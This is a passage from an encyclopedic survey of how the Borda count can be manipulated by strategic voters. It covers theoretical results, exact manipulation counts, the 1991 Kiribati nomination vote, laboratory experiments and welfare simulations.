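With four candidates, Saari found that the least susceptible scale is no longer the Borda count but 2, 2, 0 and 0, which amounts to voting for two candidates. With five it is 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and with six it is roughly 6, 6, 5, 1, 0 and 0. With very many candidates, the best scale again approaches the Borda count's equal steps. Saari argued that the Borda count is never far from the best.

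These scales come from the same kind of calculation as the three-candidate result, so they need independent support. Pritchard and Slinko (2006), in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, instead compared rules by how large a group must be to manipulate a large election. By this measure, the Borda count is the best positional rule with three or four candidates. With five or more, the best rule gives one point to each candidate in the top half of the ballot, rounding down if the number of candidates is odd. Both approaches therefore rank another rule above the Borda count for five candidates, but their results differ for four.

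Saari also warned that the answer depends on who is strategic. Suppose A and B are the two leading candidates and nobody ranks C first. Voters then have no reason to lie under plurality, because each already votes for the leading candidate she prefers. If nobody ranks C last, voters have no reason to lie under antiplurality. He argued that suitable assumptions could make any positional rule look best, and that people should distrust claims based on a few examples.

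### Exact counts for one voter

Pritchard and Wilson avoided the need for approximations by having a computer go through all the possible combinations of ballots for three candidates and up to 150 voters. Under impartial culture, with ties settled by lot, the share of profiles that a single voter can manipulate is:

| Voters | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 25.0% |
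| 4 | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 24.7% | 33.1% |
| 7 | 46.2% | 33.6% |
| 12 | 39.9% | 31.0% |
| 150 | 16.8% | 10.1% |

The Borda count does worse than plurality in committees of two, three or six voters, and better with four or five. It also does better at every size they report from seven upwards, and with 150 voters it has the lowest figure of the six positional rules they tested.

In a committee of seven or twelve, the chance that some member has an opportunity to manipulate the result is still high, at about one in three. However, that member would have to recognise the opportunity.

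### Why the chance shrinks

One voter is less likely to succeed in a larger electorate because the gaps between candidates grow while the number of points she can shift stays the same. On a random ballot with three candidates, the Borda scores of A and B differ by 1 point in four of the six rankings and by 2 points in the other two. The average squared difference is 2, so with n voters the gap between their totals has a standard deviation of √(2n). That is about 17 points with 150 voters and 173 with 15,000, but one voter can shift the gap by only 1 point in either case.

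The chance that the gap is small enough therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n. Lirong Xia proved in 2023 that many standard rules behave this way under impartial culture. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* reports his result for a group of up to B voters, whose chance is of the order of B/√n until it levels off near 1. With a hundred times as many voters, one voter's chance is about a tenth as large, so the 10.1% for 150 voters would become about 1% for 15,000.

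One voter's chance of success falls faster as the electorate grows if opinion is often lopsided. Pritchard and Wilson also calculated the chance assuming that every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, which makes large victories more common. Under the Borda count, it then drops from 18.0% with 12 voters to 2.0% with 150. The decline is nearly proportional to 1/n because the typical gap grows in proportion to the number of voters.

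### When many voters act together

Saari expected the Borda count to do badly against large coordinated groups, and he thought that earlier simulations by Nitzan and John Chamberlin pointed the same way. Pritchard and Wilson's counts for 150 voters show where the order changes. These figures assume that every division among the six rankings is equally likely:

| Largest group that can act together | Plurality | Borda count | Antiplurality |
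|---|---|---|---|
| 1 voter | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 10 voters | 15.7% | 13.7% | 24.8% |
| 20 voters | 23.2% | 25.4% | 39.6% |
| 50 voters | 28.9% | 47.5% | 50.4% |
| Any number | 29.2% | 49.7% | 50.4% |

The Borda count is less vulnerable than plurality to manipulation by groups of up to ten voters, but becomes more vulnerable somewhere between ten and twenty. With no limit on group size, it is vulnerable in about half of all cases, compared with less than a third for plurality.

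A single manipulator benefits more under plurality because each voter has more power to change the result, but a large group benefits more under the Borda count because more of its members can help. Suppose A is winning and a group wants B. Under plurality, only the voters who rank the candidates CBA can help, by switching from C to B, since the BAC voters already vote for B. Under the Borda count, each CBA voter can add a point to B by compromising, and each BAC voter can take a point from A by burying.

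Burying moves points from one rival to another without adding any to the voter's favourite, and a candidate needs more than the average score to win outright. In Borda's own example, B had exactly the average score, so B's supporters could not elect B just by burying C.

The assumed preferences matter here too. Under impartial culture, groups of up to ten can manipulate plurality in 81.9% of profiles with 150 voters and the Borda count in 59.1%, so the Borda count's advantage at that size is much wider. But impartial culture is of little use for comparing rules when groups can be any size, because Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush showed in 1996 that, for many rules, the share of vulnerable profiles then approaches 100% as the electorate grows.

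### Rules that are not positional

Saari compared the Borda count only with other positional rules. Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, compared it with Copeland's method, which scores candidates by their one-to-one victories. They worked out which sets of ballots are open to manipulation when there are three candidates and ties are broken alphabetically.

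Favardin and colleagues found that both the Borda count and Copeland's method become less vulnerable to a single voter as the electorate grows, but the Borda count is always substantially more vulnerable. Their numerical results for coalitions in small electorates were similar. They also give an example in which Copeland's method can be manipulated and the Borda count cannot, so the difference is again in how often manipulation is possible.

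Copeland's method limits what burying can do. A voter who prefers B to the winner, A, already votes for B in the contest between them. To change the result, she needs a contest involving C that is close enough for one vote to alter. Under the Borda count, ranking A below C takes a point from A whether or not the contest between A and C is close.

Comparisons that allow large coalitions are even less favourable to the Borda count. François Durand, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs, studied plurality and instant runoff in 2025, then extended his analysis to other rules in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* In his model, a share θ of the voters agree on one ranking, and each rule has a threshold like the one given earlier for the Borda count. In a large electorate, some coalition can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below the threshold, and almost never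 if it is above, so a low threshold is better.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Baldwin's and Nanson's | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| Plurality | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| Black's | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 25% | 40% | 73% |

With ten candidates, antiplurality and an elimination rule based on it are the only rules Durand analysed that have higher thresholds than the Borda count. The model is very simple, but he reports that it accurately ranked rules by vulnerability in two real data sets, one from Netflix and one from the electoral-reform group FairVote. It was less accurate for a few rules, mainly those based on last places.

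The favourable and unfavourable findings are therefore compatible. The Borda count compares well with plurality when there are three candidates, more than a handful of voters, and only one person or a small group voting strategically. It compares poorly with Copeland's method even when only one voter is strategic, and with most rules when large groups can coordinate, especially if there are many candidates.

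### Limiting the rankings voters can hold

All these counts allow voters to hold any ranking. In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi (2006) asked which rankings one would have to exclude to make the Borda count strategy-proof. Excluding nearly all rankings would make any rule strategy-proof, so they required every candidate to come first in at least one remaining ranking.

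On that condition, they prove that the Borda count is strategy-proof under every fixed tie-breaking order only if the permitted rankings are a single ordering and its cyclic rotations. A rotation moves the last candidate to the top and leaves the others in order. With four candidates, one such set is ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA.

Rotations work because they fix the gap between any two candidates. With three candidates, the permitted rankings could be ABC, CAB and BCA. Everyone who prefers A to B ranks A exactly one place higher, and everyone who prefers B to A ranks B exactly two places higher. If B is winning, a voter who prefers A to B cannot improve A's score relative to B's by casting a different permitted ballot. Of the seven pairs in the two-voter table, only ABC with BCA uses just these rankings, and the false ballot that works there, ACB, is not permitted.

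A few other sets are safe with a suitable tie-break. Barbie and colleagues give the example of ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA, which prevents manipulation if ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. But they conclude that the Borda count does badly overall, because the sets that protect it under every tie-break are few and very small. With ten candidates, such a set contains 10 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings. It is also hard to think of an electorate whose opinions would fit one.

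Single-peaked preferences are a more natural restriction, and with ten candidates placed along a line they allow 512 rankings. Voters can still manipulate the Borda count under this restriction. In the example based on Daunou's criticism, the sincere rankings, ABC and BAC, are single-peaked if B stands between A and C. The false ballot BCA is also single-peaked, and B's eight supporters elect B by casting it.

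Majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, would elect A whatever those eight electors did. More generally, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) prove in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* that majority rule is strategy-proof, even against coalitions, as long as the permitted rankings do not include a Condorcet cycle, such as ABC, BCA and CAB together. If a majority prefers A to B, the voters who prefer B are a minority and cannot reverse that contest by changing their ballots.

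Dasgupta and Maskin also show that no other rule can match majority rule in meeting the following requirements. The rule must be strategy-proof, treat all voters and all candidates equally, respect unanimous preferences, almost always produce a clear winner, and keep the same winner if losing candidates withdraw. The Borda count fails the last requirement even when everyone votes honestly, as Daunou had complained.

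In *Elections and Strategic Voting* (2019), an earlier draft, Dasgupta and Maskin drop the requirement about losing candidates and consider elections with three candidates, each of whom is the middle choice in some permitted ranking. Only majority rule and the Borda count can then meet the remaining requirements. The Borda count does so when the permitted rankings are exactly ABC, BCA and CAB, the case in which majority rule can fail to produce a winner. If any other ranking is also permitted, no rule meets the requirements.

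These results assume that voters can cast only the permitted rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin offer a partial remedy for majority rule when voters can cast any ballot. If false ballots leave no Condorcet winner, the election chooses at random from the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. Voters who dislike risk enough then have no reason to cast false ballots. The Borda count is no longer protected from manipulation in such elections, because the ABC voter in the two-voter table can cast ACB.

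## 1991 to 2009: what voters do, and who gains

Counts of vulnerable profiles measure how often a voter could manipulate an election, but not how often voters try or whether the electorate is worse off when they succeed. Real elections seldom answer either question, because a ballot doesn't reveal whether the voter ranked the candidates sincerely. Most of the evidence comes from one vote in a Pacific parliament, laboratory elections and computer simulations.

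### Kiribati's presidential candidates

The island republic of Kiribati elected its president by popular vote in 1991, but members of parliament first decided who could stand. Each member ranked four of the prospective candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the highest totals went on to a national plurality election (Reilly 2002, *Social Choice in the South Seas*). The popular first president had served the maximum three terms, and four groups in parliament each put up two candidates to succeed him.

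| Candidate | Group | 1st places | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
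| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Reilly relies on a 1993 study by Howard Van Trease, who reported that a deal between the government and the Waaki ae Boou independents was obvious as soon as counting began. They wanted to nominate Teannaki and Teiwaki and keep out Tito and Tentoa, the nationally popular leaders of the other two groups, so they gave their spare points to Boanareke and Tinga, who were nobody's first choice. Boanareke and Tinga then went home to their islands without campaigning and together won less than 10% of the national vote. Teannaki became president.

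The totals fit this account closely. Teannaki and Teiwaki had 28 first places between them, and the four candidates from their groups appeared on 28, 28, 27 and 28 ballots. Almost all of their 28 supporters must therefore have filled all four places from the joint list. The other 13 members seem to have voted for a list of their own, but they were too few. Even so, Tito would have beaten Tinga to the last nomination by 59 points to 57 if two of the members who ranked Tinga second had given that place to Tito.

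This is strong evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of false ballots, since a government member might honestly have preferred a little-known colleague to the leader of the opposition. The best sign of insincerity is that Boanareke and Tinga did not behave like people anyone wanted as president. The rule also let members give rivals fewer points than the full Borda count would have. A member could give four of the eight candidates nothing, whereas a complete ranking would have given the four rivals a total of at least 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 points.

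*An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, by Davies and colleagues, cites the Kiribati case as a sign that manipulation happens in practice. This is fair for organised groups, but the case provides little evidence about a single voter. A popular retelling, *Trouble in Kiribati*, says that the government ranked Tentoa, its most serious rival, last. But in Reilly's figures, Tito was the stronger rival, and members hurt both men by leaving them off the ballot.

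Teannaki failed to win a nomination himself in 1994, according to a High Court judgment published by PacLII, an online library of Pacific law. Reilly found no evidence of strategic voting in the general elections of nearby Nauru, which uses a different scale of points, but also hardly any evidence that voters did not vote strategically.

### Committees of three in Bonn

Experimenters can avoid the doubt about sincerity by paying people according to who wins, because they then know what each person should want. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate*, did this with 144 people, nearly all of them students, at the University of Bonn in 2006. The participants voted in committees of three on four options. The payments gave one member the preference order ABCD, another BACD and the third CBAD. If all three vote sincerely, B wins by one point.

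The first member knew the preferences of the other two, who knew only their own. By casting ADCB, the same ballot that works in Macmillan's two-voter example, the first member could elect A outright and earn €1.50 more. But A would lead by only one point. If the BACD voter cast BCAD instead, C would win and the first member would get €1.80 less than if B had won.

| Informed member's ballot | A | B | C | D | Result |
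|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (sincere) | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | B wins by 1 |
| ADCB | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | A wins by 1 |
| BACD | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | B wins by 3 |

In half of Kube and Puppe's sessions, the three members voted at the same time. In the other half, the informed member saw the other two ballots before voting. Kube and Puppe also varied whether A or B paid all three members equally, in case a sense of fairness kept people from manipulating the vote. Each participant played the informed role once, which gave 36 informed decisions in each of the four versions.

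| What the informed member knew | A pays everyone equally | B pays everyone equally |
|---|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11.1% manipulated | 16.7% manipulated |
| Their preferences and their actual ballots | 50.0% | 52.4% |

Fairness made no significant difference, but seeing the ballots raised the rate of manipulation three- or fourfold. The two rows measure slightly different things. The first counts ballots that would have elected A if the others had voted sincerely. Some of these will have failed, because a quarter of the uninformed members' ballots were not sincere. The second counts only cases in which some false ballot would have improved the result, and every manipulation in it worked.

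Few of the informed members who had to guess voted honestly. About 47% of them moved B, their second choice, to the top, usually by casting BACD. This is compromising, although B was already ahead, so the ballot only made B's victory safer. One participant explained that B already had many points from the others and that the main thing was to avoid the third or fourth option. Kube and Puppe call this satisficing, or settling for an acceptable result instead of pursuing the best one.

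They also wondered whether uninformed members were voting insincerely to defend themselves against someone better informed. In 2008 they repeated the experiment with 96 new participants, none of whom knew anyone else's preferences, and told them so. Members with the BACD and CBAD preferences were sincere about as often as before (73%, compared with 75%), so self-defence was not the reason. Several questionnaire answers suggested that people who had come to take part in an experiment felt they ought to do more than report their preferences.

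### Practice and other rules

Kube and Puppe treat their figure of about one half as an upper limit, because real elections are more complicated and their voters less experienced. But their participants had little chance to learn. They played the informed role once, for a small reward, and heard the results only at the end.

For a later paper, *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) showed participants the ballots of computerised voters, let them vote, told them the result and then gave them the same election again. Under the Borda count, people were more likely to cast the best possible ballot as they gained experience and when they spent longer deciding. Neither relationship appeared under instant runoff. Participants found the best ballot more often under the Borda count than under instant runoff, and more often with three candidates than with four. The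 best ballot is sometimes the sincere one, so these results do not measure how often people lied, but they do suggest that people can learn the Borda count's tactics.

Many participants who missed the best ballot swapped their top two candidates, much like the satisficers in Bonn. They did so more often under instant runoff.

The Borda count seems to confuse voters when they have to predict one another's tactics. In *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, Bassi (2015) compared it with plurality and approval voting (in which a voter may support any number of candidates) in games with five voters and four candidates. Voters chose best responses and voted sincerely most often under plurality and least often under the Borda count. Departing from their true rankings also helped them least reliably under the Borda count.

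### Lehtinen's dishonest voters

A successful false ballot does not necessarily harm the other voters. Lehtinen (2007) argued that strategic voting usually improves the result. The paper's title, *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, reverses the remark attributed to Borda.

Lehtinen simulated 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions, each with three candidates and 201 voters. Every ranking was equally likely. Each voter had a utility for each candidate, a number for how much the voter valued that candidate's victory. Lehtinen measured success by utilitarian efficiency, the percentage of elections won by the candidate with the highest total utility.

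Before voting, each voter received an estimate of every candidate's sincere Borda score, with a random error, as if from an opinion poll. She used these estimates to calculate p₁₂, the probability that her first choice had a higher score than her second, and p₁₃ and p₂₃, the probabilities for the other two comparisons. Her utilities for her first, second and third choices are u₁, u₂ and u₃. In Lehtinen's model, she has two possible reasons to misreport her preferences.

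She may bury her second choice if she doesn't much like that candidate, expects a close race between her top two, and thinks her last choice is unlikely to win. She does so if the possible gain, weighted by how close the race looks, exceeds the possible loss by more than a threshold τ:

(1 − 2|p₁₂ − ½|)(u₁ − u₂) − (1 − p₁₃)(1 − p₂₃)[p₁₂(u₁ − u₃) + (1 − p₁₂)(u₂ − u₃)] > τ

She may instead compromise by moving her second choice to the top, if she likes that candidate and her favourite looks beaten:

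(1 − 2|p₂₃ − ½|)(u₂ − u₃) − p₁₂p₁₃(u₁ − u₂) > τ

Suppose a voter's utilities for her first, second and third choices are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that p₁₂ is 0.7, p₁₃ is 0.8 and p₂₃ is 0.7. Burying her second choice gains her 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and loses her about 0.04, for a net gain of about 0.20. (Lehtinen's figure of 0.1824 leaves out one factor.) She buries her second choice if τ is 0 but votes sincerely if it is 0.25. About 60% of the voters misreported their preferences when τ was 0, 10–12% when it was 0.25, and under 2% when it was 0.5. Lehtinen thought the result at 0.25 was closest to real elections.

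### Why false ballots can help

Voters decide whether to misreport their rankings partly by how strongly they feel, which a sincere ranking doesn't show. Suppose ten voters rank the candidates ABC and eleven rank them BAC. The ABC voters value A at 1, B at 0.2 and C at 0. The BAC voters value B at 1, A at 0.8 and C at 0. A has the higher total utility, 18.8 to B's 13, but B wins the Borda count by one point if everyone votes sincerely.

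An ABC voter gains 0.8 if the winner changes from B to A, while a BAC voter loses only 0.2. With τ at 0.25, all the ABC voters therefore bury B and none of the BAC voters buries A.

| Who votes insincerely | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 32 | 0 | B wins |
| The ten ABC voters | 31 | 22 | 10 | A wins |
| Everyone | 20 | 22 | 21 | B wins |

Lehtinen calls this counterbalancing. Voters on every side can misreport their preferences, but they do so more often to help a widely liked candidate than to hurt one. Compromising has the same effect, because voters whose favourite has no chance will move a second choice to the top only if they like that candidate.

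In the simulations, strategic voting raised utilitarian efficiency under almost all the assumptions. The improvement was largest when voters who ranked one particular candidate second tended to like that candidate a lot, while voters who ranked another candidate second tended to dislike that one. Lehtinen considers such patterns realistic. Strategic voting did not raise efficiency when τ was 0 and there was little or no such pattern.

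When voters could only compromise, the results improved with or without a pattern, but when they could only bury, the results improved only if the pattern was strong. Lehtinen's conclusion that even burying increases welfare is therefore too general, and burying is the kind of misreporting that critics of the Borda count have complained about most.

The benefit did not require every voter to be strategic. If all the voters with one ranking stayed sincere, efficiency fell only a little, because voters with any given ranking sometimes have reason to raise their second choice and sometimes to lower it. The accuracy of the polls also mattered less than Lehtinen expected. Part of the reason may be how the model turns estimates into probabilities. A voter who hears that A leads B by 10 points is about 69% sure that A is ahead if the estimates contain no error, and still about 63% sure at the largest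 error Lehtinen tried.

### Adding up different people's utilities

The measure requires adding one person's utility to another's, and many economists deny that anyone can compare the two. Suppose the election in the example matters four times as much to each BAC voter as assumed. B's total is then 46 and A's is 45.2, so the false ballots have elected the wrong candidate, even though no voter's ranking has changed.

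Lehtinen replies that the benefit survived when the simulations used various other scales, and that very unequal scales would conflict with the principle that each person should count roughly equally. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015), he also argues that a comparison between voting rules is fair as long as it applies the same utilities to every rule. That answers the charge of favouring one rule, but a critic can still reject total utility as the goal.

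Strategic voting looks harmful if the goal is to elect the Condorcet winner. Eleven of the 21 voters in the example prefer B, so the ten ABC voters have defeated the Condorcet winner. In the simulations, strategic voting also clearly reduced the share of elections won by the Condorcet winner. Lehtinen thinks it would be biased to ignore strength of feeling when judging voters whose behaviour depends on it. Someone who believes that a majority should prevail need not accept this, and can cite the same simulations as evidence of harm.

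Demeze and colleagues count how many voters prefer the manipulated result to the sincere one, which avoids comparing utilities. They consider only stable results, meaning those where no group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots together. In large three-candidate elections under the Borda count, between half and two-thirds of the voters then gain from manipulation. With m candidates, the upper limit on this share is 1 − 1/m.

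With three candidates, the lower limit holds because a majority that preferred the sincere winner and knew the other ballots could always arrange its own to bring that candidate back. A's victory in the example is therefore unstable, since B wins again if at least ten of the eleven BAC voters bury A. Plurality has the same limits as the Borda count, so this result is no reason to choose one over the other.

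### When voters expect each other's tactics

The voters in Lehtinen's model do not consider that others may also vote strategically. They see polls of sincere scores and vote as if those scores were a good prediction of the count. Lehtinen acknowledges that this distorts their information.

The omission matters because the danger Laplace saw, that mutual burying would help a mediocre candidate, arises when voters respond to each other. If everyone in the example buries, C finishes with 21 points, one short of B, although all 21 voters sincerely rank C last. A poll of sincere opinion would have shown C with zero points and no sign of this result. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996) uses a theory in which voters' expectations have to match the result. For the Borda count, the theory predicts a close three-way race with a good deal of strategic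 voting, and close three-way races often occurred in the laboratory.

*Trouble in Kiribati* includes the mathematician Warren D. Smith's account of the worst case, a hiring vote he took part in at a research institute. Smith recalls that the scientists quickly learned to put their favourite first and every serious rival last, and that "a non-entity was elected". The account is one participant's memory and gives no figures, but it describes a small group of determined colleagues, very different from Lehtinen's 201 voters with their opinion polls.

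### One manipulator, and other rules

Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated a setting closer to that one, a small panel in which one member knows all the other ballots and votes to get the best result for themselves. Most of their tests used a panel of ten members and between 3 and 100 candidates. Strategic voting usually reduced welfare under the Borda count, though by much less than under rules that mainly penalise low places.

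One of their measures scores a winner by average position in the voters' true rankings. On sincere ballots the Borda count always elects the candidate who does best by that standard, so a manipulator can only match that result or make it worse. Their measures also leave out any strength of feeling that the rankings don't capture, and a lone manipulator has nobody to counterbalance her. The results therefore don't contradict Lehtinen's findings, but they limit those findings to electorates in which many people can act strategically.

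Ianovski and colleagues also describe a study by Lu and others of a group of manipulating voters who knew the other voters' preferences only roughly. Using data from Dublin West, an Irish constituency, the study found that the group often had a high chance of changing a Borda result, but that the other voters never lost more than 5% of their welfare. A group can more easily elect a candidate whom many others already support than one they detest.

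Lehtinen found that strategic voting could improve outcomes under all the common rules he had studied, and said that the results gave no clear reason to prefer the Borda count. He claimed only that it might cope better than some others with poor information and with a mixture of honest and strategic voters. Plurality had more room to improve than the Borda count. In Lehtinen's simulations, as Ianovski and colleagues report them, strategic voting raised plurality's utilitarian efficiency from about 35% to as much as 95%. When Ianovski and colleagues tested rules with a single manipulator, plurality was one of the few to improve consistently, but it still produced the lowest welfare.

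## 2004 to 2026: what the weakness means for adopting a points rule

The Borda count and plurality differ only in how many points they give to each place on the ballot. An assembly choosing between them, or designing its own scale, can therefore work out in advance how much a false ballot could gain. Let s(1) be the points for first place, s(2) for second, and so on down to s(m) for last. For a voter who truly ranks x in place p and the current winner, w, in place q, the swing is still the largest lead that any ballot can give x over w, minus the lead on her sincere ballot:

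swing = [s(1) − s(m)] − [s(p) − s(q)]

The Borda swing given earlier applies when each place is worth one point more than the next. The table compares three rules for four candidates, each using a scale from 3 points down to 0.

| What the voter wants | Plurality (3, 0, 0, 0) | Borda count (3, 2, 1, 0) | Voting for two (3, 3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice to beat 2nd | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1st choice to beat 3rd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
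| 2nd choice to beat 3rd | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2nd choice to beat 4th | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd choice to beat 4th | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A plurality voter can never help her favourite with a false ballot, because her honest vote already gives the favourite all 3 points and the rivals none. She can only move all 3 points from her favourite to someone she likes less. The Borda count lets a voter misreport either to help her favourite or to help a candidate she likes less, but limits each kind of misreporting to 2 points. When everyone votes for two candidates, an honest ballot gives the voter's favourite and her second choice the same points. She can put her favourite 3 points ahead of her second choice by giving her other vote to someone with no chance.

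The Borda count's equal steps keep the largest swing as small as possible. The m − 1 steps from first place to last add up to the whole scale, so at least one step is no bigger than 1/(m − 1) of it. A voter who truly ranks x and w on either side of that step can widen the gap between them by the rest of the scale, a swing of at least (m − 2)/(m − 1). No swing under the Borda count is larger than that, while any scale with unequal steps has a step smaller than 1/(m − 1), so its largest swing is bigger. The advantage over plurality, where the largest swing is the whole scale, shrinks as candidates are added. The Borda count's largest swing is two-thirds of the scale with four candidates and eight-ninths with ten.

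### How many honest votes a false one is worth

Berker and colleagues measure a false ballot in honest votes. They imagine a voter, Alice, who could spend election day working out a false ballot or driving like-minded neighbours to the polls. How many neighbours would she need to be sure of doing at least as well? They call the answer the rule's manipulation leverage. (An earlier version of the paper, which they revised in November 2026, called it manipulation potential.)

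Suppose one of n voters lies on her ballot to get the best result she can. Suppose instead that she votes sincerely and k more copies of her sincere ballot are added. The leverage is the smallest k for which the second result is at least as good for her as the first in every election with n voters, and stays so however many more copies are added.

The last condition is there because extra support can lead to a worse result for the voter. Berker and colleagues describe an instant-runoff election with 27 voters and five candidates in which one voter can elect her third choice with a false ballot. If two to six copies of her vote sincerely instead, her second choice wins. With 8 to 18 copies, her last choice wins, and her favourite is sure to win only with 20 or more.

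Under the Borda count with m candidates, adding m − 2 copies of a voter's sincere ballot always gives her a result at least as good as she could get with a false ballot. Suppose a false ballot elects x, and let y be any candidate she likes less than x. The false ballot puts x at most m − 1 points ahead of y, so x can't be more than m − 1 points behind y on everyone else's ballots. Each sincere ballot puts x at least 1 point ahead of y, so her own ballot and the m − 2 copies together put x at least m − 1 points ahead, which makes up the deficit. If x and y tie, they must also have tied when she cast the false ballot, and a fixed tie-breaking order that favoured x then will do so again. The winner is therefore x or someone she likes better. Further copies only help x against y.

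One copy fewer may not be enough. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates ABCD, another ranks them BDCA, and ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. B beats A by 5 points to 3. If the first voter casts ACDB instead, all four candidates tie at 3 and A wins. If the first voter keeps ABCD and one extra copy of that ballot is added, B still beats A by 7 to 6. With two extra copies, A and B tie at 9 and A wins.

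In the earlier 13-voter election, D led C by 27 points to 26, and a voter whose true order was ABCD elected C by 28 to 27 by casting CABD. If she instead votes sincerely and two more voters cast ABCD, each gives C one point, and C again wins by 28 to 27. Under instant runoff, her false ballot also elects C instead of D, but two more ABCD ballots would not guarantee her as good a result. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, D can keep winning until 12 additional ABCD ballots give A an absolute majority.

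| Rule | Leverage | 4 candidates, 13 voters | 4 candidates, 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 6 | 500 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Black's rule | n − 1 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Equal points for first and second place | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Plurality does badly because extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot can't help her second choice. Suppose six of 13 voters vote for B, six vote for C, and one, who ranks the candidates ABC, votes for A. If the tie-break favours C, C wins. The A voter can elect B by switching her vote to B, but extra copies of her sincere ballot all count for A, who needs six of them to overtake C.

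If a points rule gives first and second place equal points, adding copies of a voter's sincere ballot may never achieve what that voter could by ranking insincerely. Suppose every voter ranks A first and B second, and the tie-break favours B. One voter can elect A by moving B to the bottom, but adding any number of sincere ballots leaves A and B tied, so B still wins.

Berker and colleagues prove that, subject to some restrictions on n, either the Borda count or plurality has the lowest leverage of any positional rule. The Borda count does better once there are roughly twice as many voters as candidates. For a panel of ten choosing among 20 applicants, plurality has a leverage of 5 and the Borda count has a leverage of 18.

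They also prove that, when the number of voters is odd, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. Under Black's rule, for example, a single false ballot can create a Condorcet winner where there was none, and matching its effect may take enough honest voters to form a majority.

### A limit for every rule

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on the Borda count's guarantee if it treats all voters equally and lets each candidate win with some set of ballots. Any limit on such a rule's leverage that holds for every number of voters is at least m − 2. With three candidates, no such rule can guarantee a leverage of 0, which already follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With more candidates, the new theorem is stronger, because some voter can gain more by lying than by casting an honest vote with m − 3 extra copies.

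This holds for rules that use points because at least one step is no bigger than 1/(m − 1) of the scale, so a false ballot that uses the whole scale can match m − 1 sincere ones. To cover rules without points, Berker and colleagues consider electorates so finely balanced that tiny changes could elect any of the candidates. In these electorates, the effects of ballots on pairs of candidates have to balance around a cycle, much as points do. They found this proof by working with an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and then rewrote it.

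The theorem allows a rule to have lower leverage in a small electorate, as plurality does for the panel of ten. No one yet knows whether some rule's leverage could grow much more slowly than the number of voters.

A limit that doesn't depend on n is also useful when every voter can add copies of their sincere ballot. Under the Borda count, if each voter must choose between casting one false ballot and casting a sincere ballot with m − 2 extra copies, the sincere option is never worse for that voter, whatever the others do. Plurality and instant runoff don't guarantee this for any number of copies. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, and each adds k copies. Whoever wins is some voter's last choice. If C wins, the ABC voter can give up her copies and cast BCA instead. BCA then has k + 2 ballots and CAB has k + 1, so B wins.

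### What leverage leaves out

Leverage measures only the worst case, not how often it arises. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that several studies of frequency rank the Borda count as more manipulable than other rules, and they see no clear relationship between leverage and frequency. Their results also don't extend to groups of voters, who have done the best-documented damage, as in Kiribati.

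The comparison also matters only to someone who can find more voters. A shareholder can buy more shares and a party can improve its turnout, but a member of a hiring committee can't add two allies to the committee. If she knows how her colleagues will vote, she loses nothing by burying a rival, and the fact that two honest allies would have achieved as much doesn't deter her. The measure suits large elections with scarce information and low turnout, but it offers little reassurance about the small, well-informed bodies that worried Daunou and Laplace.

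*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) studies elections that produce a full ranking instead of a single winner. It uses the incentive ratio, which compares a voter's utility after a false ballot with her utility after a sincere one. With three or more candidates, the ratio is infinite for every positional rule, including the Borda count, so unlike leverage it does not distinguish between the rules. But the proof relies on a voter who gets zero utility from the sincere result, so even a tiny gain counts as an infinite improvement.

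### Adding candidates

Each new candidate increases the largest swing a Borda voter can cause by one point. New candidates can also change the result even when every ballot is honest, as Daunou had noticed. In *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, John Quiggin (2004) argued that this makes the rule unworkable wherever anyone can stand for election.

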